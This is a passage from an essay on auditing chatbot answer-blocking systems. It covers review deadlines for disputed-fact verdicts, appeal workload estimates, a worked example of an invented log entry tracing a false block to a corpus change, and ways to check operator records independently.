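Facebook withdrew its rule against calling COVID-19 man-made after less than four months. With an expiry date, someone would have to reconsider such a verdict even if nobody complained. The EU's database has fields for when a restriction ends, but none for the conditions it depends on. An operator needs to record both, as in "Review on 1 September, or when the new employment figures come out."

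An operator that rechecks 5,000 verdicts on disputed facts every three months, at half an hour each, would need 10,000 hours a year, or about six full-time staff, which a large developer could easily afford. Verdicts on settled facts, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, don't need to expire. Critics may worry that expiry gives campaigners a regular chance to reopen settled questions, and that falsehoods will spread whenever the staff fall behind. To limit this, when a verdict lapses, the operator could show the claim with the evidence against it instead of blocking it.

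Appeals catch mistakes between reviews, but appeals over single chatbot answers have little precedent. Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it processes, but alongside its figures for banned accounts. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, blocks one in a thousand, and users appeal against 1% of the blocks, the operator receives 1,000 appeals daily. At ten minutes each, that is work for about 21 people on eight-hour days. Grouping appeals by rule would reduce the load, since correcting one bad rule can settle hundreds of appeals. Organised groups will file appeals too, so reviewers should go by the evidence and not by the number of complaints.

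### Reading one log entry

This invented entry records a blocked answer about the minimum wage.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does raising the minimum wage cost young people jobs? |
| Withheld sentence | "Several studies find job losses among young workers." |
| Accuracy check | Blocked: score 0.31, threshold 0.70 |
| Topic check | Allowed |
| Code shown to the user | No support in our documents |
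| Reference corpus | Version 18, in use since 2 May |
| Last change to the corpus | Removed 11 studies as "out of date" |
| Requested by / approved by | Policy team / policy team |
| Next review | None set |

The topic check allowed the sentence, so a topic rule did not cause the block. The block is a false positive because the sentence claims only that certain studies exist, and the auditor finds several in a library. The auditor reruns the truth check with version 17 of the corpus, which the operator has kept. The sentence scores 0.86 and passes, so the change on 2 May caused the block.

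Next, the auditor reads the 11 studies. If the policy team removed everything published before 2010, and most of those studies happened to find job losses, this is drift. If nine of the 11 found losses, and equally old studies that found none are still in the corpus, "out of date" doesn't explain the removal. An email requesting the removal because of the studies' conclusions would show that it was repurposing. Without the corpus version and the record of the change, the auditor would have seen only the false positive.

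### When the records are false

Someone could have invented that entry. Brandes wrote a record that falsely described a split decision as unanimous, and it passed all four automatic checks in the study. No check that reads only the record can catch this kind of lie. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

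The best protection is a second record that the operator doesn't write. The user's copy of the reason code is one, and a cloud supplier's log may be another. Outside researchers can create a third by asking their own questions and comparing the answers with the operator's log. Few developers now offer researchers much help with this. Wan and colleagues found that five of 13 developers disclosed that they give researchers free credits to use their models, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offer specialised access and to how many users. In another index, 23 of 30 AI agents came with no data from third-party testing, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

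Operators can reasonably object that their logs contain private conversations. An operator could avoid exposing these by giving researchers test accounts and showing them the full logs for those accounts only. It would then have to filter the test accounts as strictly as any others. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions through ordinary accounts that the operator doesn't know are theirs, and comparing which answers it blocks.
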